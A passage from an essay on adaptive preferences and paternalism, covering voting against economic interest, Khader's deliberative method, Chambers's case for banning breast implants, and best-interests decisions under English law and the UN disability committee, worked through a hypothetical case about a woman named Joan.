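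The first survey covered 1,198 Americans, roughly 500 Democrats, 500 Republicans and 200 independents. Each person gave an opinion on five social issues, such as abortion and immigration, and five economic ones, such as health care and the minimum wage. Each then divided 100 points among the ten issues according to how much they mattered in choosing a candidate. On average, a social issue got 9 points and an economic issue got 11. People in the lowest income group (below $10,000 a year) gave each social issue about 8.4 points, and those in the highest ($150,000 or more) gave about 1.1 points, or 13 per cent, more.

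In their model, a voter judges a party by

(1 − *w*) × *M* + *w* × *P*

where *M* is how well its policies suit her economically, *P* is how well they fit her values, and *w* is the weight she gives to values, which rises with income. The survey can illustrate this. The poorest respondents gave the five social issues about 42 points in total and the richest about 47.5, so let *w* be 0.42 for a poor moral conservative and 0.475 for a rich moral liberal. Suppose that each would gain 100 in *M* from one party and 100 in *P* from the other. The poor voter leans towards her economic interest by 58 to 42, and the rich voter by only 52.5 to 47.5. If each also has some unrelated reason to like or dislike a candidate, it is more likely to tip the rich voter into voting against his economic interest.

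To see whether people vote this way, Enke and colleagues used the election surveys from 1988 to 2020 and a survey about moral values that covered the 2016 election. They compared people in the top third for income who had liberal moral views with people in the bottom third who had conservative ones. In both datasets, the rich moral liberals were more than 20 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than the poor moral conservatives were to vote Republican. Democrats were over-represented in the data, but a significant gap remained after the researchers corrected for this. In the published version, Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025) use this result to caution against thinking that the working class is especially driven by values.

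The voting gap supports that warning better than the survey of issue weights does. Income explained almost none of the differences in how people divided their points, and a shift of five or six points in 100 seems too small to account for a 20-point gap in voting.

Enke and colleagues also defined "against economic interest" narrowly, as any vote for the Democrats by someone in the top third or for the Republicans by someone in the bottom third. They did not work out what either party's policies would have cost anyone. A well-paid hospital manager whose job depends on public spending may do better under the Democrats, and a poorly paid oil worker may do better under the Republicans.

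Even if the poor voter is less likely to vote this way, there is reason to worry more about her, because the same financial loss reduces her welfare much more. Losing $2,000 a year may mean a cheaper holiday for the rich liberal and unpaid heating bills for the poor conservative. A critic could defend Frank's concern on these grounds, but he would then be arguing that her values lead her to give up too much, not that someone tricked her into having them.

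### Medicaid and Trump's voters

The argument returned in 2025, when Trump and the Republicans in Congress cut spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and extended large tax cuts for the well-off. The economist Jeffrey Frankel thinks Frank's explanation fits Trump's supporters even better than it fitted the voters of 2004. In *Do Voters Pursue Their Economic Self-Interest?*, Frankel (2025) sets out three common explanations for why people end up with policies that hurt them: the politician misled them, the politician tried to keep his promises and failed, or the voters did not understand what the policies would do. He thinks the first two apply less to Trump than to most presidents, because Trump has mostly kept his promises and his party controlled Congress. The third may apply to tariffs and to the attempts to repeal the Affordable Care Act, which had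 expanded health insurance.

Frankel adds a fourth explanation, that some voters are not trying to serve their economic interests at all. A man on Medicaid may expect Trump to cut it and vote for him anyway because he believes in small government. He can keep using Medicaid without hypocrisy, since he wants everyone to give it up together. Others may care more about abortion or foreign policy, and have to accept all of a candidate's policies to get the ones they want.

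Frankel cites a poll from October 2023 as evidence that people use politics to express loyalties. In it, 54 per cent of adults said their own finances were good, but 73 per cent said the national economy was poor. This fits his explanation, though someone can be doing well and still notice that others are not. It is also weak evidence about why anyone on Medicaid voted for Trump.

The Liberal Patriot's *Does the Working Class Vote Against Its Interests?* calls the question "perennially misguided". It accepts that cuts to health insurance and food assistance would hurt poorer regions, but argues that Democrats have offered to protect these benefits while saying little about how to bring back decent jobs. It adds that people in a town where many need food assistance may see that need as a sign of failure. On this view, critics misjudge what these voters want, which is still largely economic.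 The essay admits that Republicans offered few policies for such places, so voters who wanted jobs may still have been wrong about who would provide them.

A single voter can hardly harm herself by her vote in any case. If losing Medicaid would cost her $20,000 over a presidential term, and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the election, voting for the other candidate would save her a fifth of a cent on average. Ines was in much the same position, since her decision to join the revolt would barely have changed its chances. If the charge is true, it is true of low-income voters as a group, who could have kept their insurance by voting differently together. Frankel makes the related point that people must go to the polls for some reason other than deciding the result, such as duty or loyalty to a side, and that the same reason may determine how they vote.

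Finding out which explanation fits would require asking Medicaid recipients who voted for Trump what they expected. A recipient who thought the cuts would affect only other people was mistaken about a fact, and may change her mind when she loses her coverage. One who expected to lose coverage and would vote the same way again has put her principles ahead of her health insurance, and telling her what it was worth will not change her mind. One who expected a new factory to give her a job with insurance wants the same thing for herself as her critics do, and in a few years they can all see whether the factory opened.

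## Rules for deciding on another person's behalf

Doctors and social workers often have to act before anyone knows who is right about a person's interests, so they need a rule for deciding. Critics of a voter, by contrast, can wait to see whether the factory opens.

### The man on the bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn the man, a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. This is the standard example of *soft paternalism*, which allows interference only when a person does not know what he is doing or is not choosing freely, or temporarily to find out whether this is so. Once the man knows the bridge is unsafe, a soft paternalist lets him cross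 if he still wants to. A *hard paternalist* would sometimes hold him back even then, for his own good.

How far a soft paternalist may interfere depends on what counts as a free choice. Under Narayan's minimal test, almost any adult who knows the bridge is unsafe may cross it. Someone with a more demanding theory of autonomy could overrule the Deferential Wife and still call it soft paternalism. Khader objects to such theories partly for this reason.

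Mill's case is also unusually easy because the bystander knows something the man does not. But oppressed people often know more than outsiders about how a change would affect them, and Khader adds that a reformer who overrides their resistance loses information that could have improved the reform.

### Asking first

Khader therefore wants public institutions to work out any intervention with the people it is for. She calls her method *deliberative perfectionism*. Perfectionists hold that some ways of living are better for people than others, whatever they happen to want, and that institutions may promote them. Cudd, reviewing Khader's 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a procedure that comes to roughly this:

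1. An agency starts with an idea of basic flourishing that is vague and minimal enough for people in any culture to accept.
2. If people seem to prefer something that falls short of it, and live in conditions that make flourishing difficult, the agency suspects an adaptive preference.
3. It asks them why they choose as they do and what they think a good life would be.
4. They decide together what to change, if anything, and how.

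The third step guards against three mistakes. Suppose an aid worker notices that the women in a village eat after the men and get less. She may conclude that the women think they deserve less, when in fact they would eat more if there were more food. Khader calls this "psychologizing the structural". Or she may treat flourishing as a single quantity and miss a trade-off, as when a wife goes hungry to keep the goodwill of the in-laws she depends on. Or she may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for deprivation, for example if the women are fasting for a festival and will eat well next week.

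If a woman is making the best of bad conditions, Khader would change the conditions and leave her preferences alone. Cudd asks why the preference should then be called adaptive, since nothing is wrong with it. A wife who willingly accepts less food may still fight hard for her daughter's schooling, and Khader thinks an agency can build on such resistance.

Asking can also reveal dangers in a plan. Khader criticises programmes that lend small sums to women and describe the extra income as empowerment, because a woman who earns more may face more violence from her husband. Cudd replies that this criticism lets violent men decide what counts as an improvement, and that the answer is to both raise women's incomes and reduce the violence. But an agency that had not asked might not know about the violence.

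### Whose standard it is

The agency asks people questions, but it also decides whose lives look deficient enough to ask about. Khader replies that her idea of flourishing is too vague to belong to any one culture, and that the people concerned fill in the details. This defence works if they want to flourish, but Khader admits that some people do not and that they are difficult cases for her theory. Cudd suggests that an agency could cite the harm these people do to others by helping to keep an oppressive system going. That may justify intervening, but for the good of others rather than their own.

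The two sides of the conversation also have unequal power. Villagers who need a well have good reason to tell the agency that pays for wells what it wants to hear, as the peasants Scott describes did with their lords.

A different objection is that Khader leaves out autonomy. She does so partly because she thinks telling women their preferences are not autonomous encourages outsiders to make these women abandon their values. Cudd replies that even if it would be wrong to make people abandon their values, it does not follow that they hold those values autonomously.

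Khader's definition may depend on autonomy too, because it exempts preferences that would persist under better conditions. Severe religious fasting does the same damage to the body whether or not the commitment behind it would last, so the natural reason for the exemption is that a lasting commitment is the person's own. One repair would let an agency question a harmful preference only if the person never had an alternative she could take seriously. The agency would then leave alone a depressed man who had seriously considered treatment and decided against it. This rule protects people's choices better, but it also leaves some people badly off.

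Asking can do harm as well. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) broadly supports Khader but proposes replacing the word "preferences" with four others: beliefs, choices, desires and values. Correcting a belief may do a person little harm. If one of the Bengali widows learned that her tiredness was anaemia, she would still be the same person with the same aims. Values are more central to people's sense of who they are, and trying to change them is likely to cause inner conflict and distress and leave people less able to act. Communities also hold some values sacred, so members violate them just by weighing them against something else. Asking a devout woman how much schooling would compensate her for giving up her veil may therefore hurt her even if she refuses the trade.

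People sometimes rethink their deepest values without coming to harm, so the risk probably depends largely on who raises the subject and how. But an agency that can achieve its aim by supplying facts or better options has a good reason to try that first.

### Banning the option

In *Sex, Culture, and Justice*, Clare Chambers (2007) thinks that the state should sometimes forbid a harmful choice. She discusses a survey of 164 women in Oxfordshire about their shoes. More than 80 per cent would not change their style of shoe to improve a foot problem, and one in five wore high heels to please a boyfriend, husband or boss. Nobody had deceived these women, and most liberals would say that their shoes are their own business. Chambers asks whether such a choice leaves the person worse off (*disadvantage*) and whether social norms press her to make it (*influence*). If both are true, she thinks there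 is probably an injustice that the state may act against.

Chambers's best-known proposal is to ban cosmetic breast implants by prosecuting surgeons and manufacturers, not the women who get them. *Should we Prohibit Breast Implants?* (Laimann, 2015) sets out her argument. Women whose breasts do not fit a certain ideal lose respect and some kinds of work. Surgery is painful, carries long-term risks and usually leads to further operations, while men can get comparable rewards without it. An athlete may also damage her body, but hard training would help her break a record whatever other people thought of it, whereas implants bring rewards only because of what other people think. Even so, Chambers would consider a ban only where it was not "vastly disproportional" to the harm.

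She denies that this is paternalistic. She argues that most women who have the surgery would prefer to get the rewards without it, and that a ban would make that possible by undermining the norm. Laimann doubts that most women think this way, since many have come to share the ideal. A woman might also want the norm to disappear but still object to the state controlling what she does with her body.

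Laimann's main objection to a ban is that the norm behind the surgery may not disappear soon enough for the women affected to benefit. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a woman without implants would lose 3 units of wellbeing a year, or 60 over a 20-year career. Surgery would reduce her wellbeing by 20 units, so she chooses it. Under a ban she loses 3 units for every year the norm survives, so she is better off than with surgery only if the norm disappears within about six years and eight months. Laimann thinks it could easily last for decades. Advertisers could still use edited photographs, and the look might become more desirable as it became rarer. The women whom the norm already hurts most would then bear the burden of ending it, although society as a whole sustains it.

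Chambers also argues that allowing the surgery treats a woman's feeling of inadequacy as reasonable, and that a ban would show her more respect. Laimann replies that a woman can see exactly what is wrong with the norm and still decide that surgery is the least bad way to live with it. Khader adds that restricting beauty practices may harm disabled women in particular, by removing one way they can resist the assumption that they have no sexuality.

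Laimann proposes a combination of measures instead of a ban: public education, media regulation, fuller information for patients (including how implants affect women's standing), and payments to women who decide against surgery. In the example, the woman would refuse surgery for a payment worth more than 40 units to her. The payments would put the cost on society, but officials would struggle to tell who had really considered surgery, since most women never have it.

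### Best interests in English law

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions for adults who cannot make them for themselves. A person may be able to make one decision and not another, and nobody may treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. Marta could turn down any number of jobs without being treated as unable to decide for that reason alone. In this respect the Act resembles soft paternalism.

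Anyone who decides for a person who lacks capacity must act in her "best interests", a term that Parliament deliberately left undefined, according to the official notes to the Act. Under section 4, the decision-maker must consider all the relevant circumstances, including whether she is likely to regain capacity, and must help her take part in the decision as far as he can. He must also consider her past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she could decide, and what her carers think would be best for her. He may not base the decision only on her age, appearance or condition.

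The Supreme Court first interpreted these rules in the case of David James, a musician of about 68 who entered hospital in May 2012. Infections, a stroke and a cardiac arrest left him dependent on a ventilator and unable to make decisions about his treatment. He still kissed his wife, smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper and seemed to enjoy videos on his son's phone. The hospital asked a court to declare that, if he got worse, doctors could withhold resuscitation, kidney support and powerful drugs for low blood pressure. His family disagreed, saying that he had been determined to beat cancer and would feel the same about his current illness.

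An independent specialist at first advised against even the treatment Mr James was already getting, because Mr James would never work as a musician again. The specialist later withdrew this opinion, which had relied on one standard for a good life instead of the patient's own. The judge refused the hospital's request in December 2012. Mr James then became much worse, the Court of Appeal granted the request, and he died on 31 December.

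Hale (2013), writing for the Supreme Court in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James*, said the test is meant to look at things "from the patient's point of view", and that recovery means regaining a life the patient himself would think worthwhile. She disagreed with the Court of Appeal, which had given priority to his medical interests, and with one of its judges, who had asked what a reasonable patient would want. But the patient's wishes do not automatically prevail. "We cannot always have what we want", she wrote, and a patient cannot make doctors give a treatment they think clinically wrong. She agreed with the Court of Appeal's decision because his condition had declined so far by then.

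### Will and preferences

In *General comment No. 1*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2014) rejects the best-interests test for adults. The committee monitors the UN disability convention, and the comment gives its interpretation of Article 12, on equality before the law. The committee says that nobody should lose the legal power to decide because of poor decision-making skills. It argues that tests of those skills discriminate against disabled people and assume that an assessor can accurately judge how someone else's mind works.

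States should instead help people make their own decisions, for example through a trusted friend, clearer information or a plan written in advance. If, after "significant efforts", nobody can find out what a person wants, others must follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. They may have to rely on her relatives, who often guess wrong. The committee also wants people protected from *undue influence*, which it recognises by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. But people keep the right to take risks and make mistakes.

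After Hale's judgment, the two tests are closer than their names suggest, because both consider the person's own values. Under the Act, however, the person's wishes are one consideration among several, but the committee wants others to find out what those wishes are and follow them.

Both tests are still in use. The Act remains in force, and the comment, as guidance on a treaty, does not override it. The committee has kept its position. The International Disability Alliance's (2025) collection of the committee's recommendations includes one that North Korea abolish "all forms of substituted decision-making".

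A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 gave more weight to what people without capacity say, though on a different question. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, explain that since 2014 the courts had counted people as deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, partly so that someone independent would regularly review their care. The Supreme Court overruled that test and held that a person without legal capacity can consent to such an arrangement if she has a basic understanding of her living situation and shows that she accepts it. Silence can count as acceptance if she had a realistic chance to object, but courts should consider whether sedatives kept her quiet.

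The ruling concerns liberty and does not change section 4. It gives weight to the views of people whom the law had often discounted. But a woman who has spent forty years in institutions may accept a locked door because she has never lived without one, and her contentment may now deprive her of a review that could have led to something better.

### One case, three answers

Suppose Joan, who is 58 and has a learning disability, keeps house for her brother Len. He spends her benefits and won't take her to the diabetes clinic. The council offers her a flat with daily help, but she says she wants to stay.

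Under Khader's method, the missed appointments are a reason to ask Joan about her life. She tells a social worker that Len would be lonely, that she loves the garden, and that if she left she could never come back. She is mistaken about the last point, so the social worker offers her a fortnight in the flat and promises that she can go home. Both legal tests would also support giving her this chance to find out what she wants. Joan tries the flat, goes home and says she is staying there. By now she has an ulcer on her foot and may lose her leg without daily care. She refuses to have that care at Len's house.

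| What the social worker finds | Khader's method | Mental Capacity Act | UN committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan understands the danger and wants to stay | Keep talking and improve her options | She decides, however unwisely | She decides, with any support she wants |
| Joan wants to stay but cannot weigh the danger | Keep talking and improve her options | A court may move her if that is best overall | She stays, with support |
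| Joan becomes too ill to communicate, and nobody knows what she wants | The method has little to work with | Choose what is best for her, considering her past wishes and values | Choose what she would most probably want |
| Joan says she wants to stay because Len threatens her | Help her get safe, then ask again | Give less weight to what she says | Protect her from Len, then follow her wishes |

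The approaches differ most in the second row. Khader's method was designed for agencies with time to talk, and gives the social worker no guidance if Joan still refuses and the ulcer is getting worse. A judge applying the Act would weigh the risk to Joan's leg against the loss of the garden and Len's company and her distress at being moved, and would have to ask how much each matters to her. He could overrule her even if she had never wavered. The committee would not let him, and would object even to his asking whether she can weigh the danger.

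The Act seems to lead to the better decision about Joan's leg, because she could go home if she were miserable in the flat, but she could not get the leg back if she lost it. If the council wanted to sell her home to pay for her care, the move would also be hard to undo, and the case for following her wishes would be much stronger.
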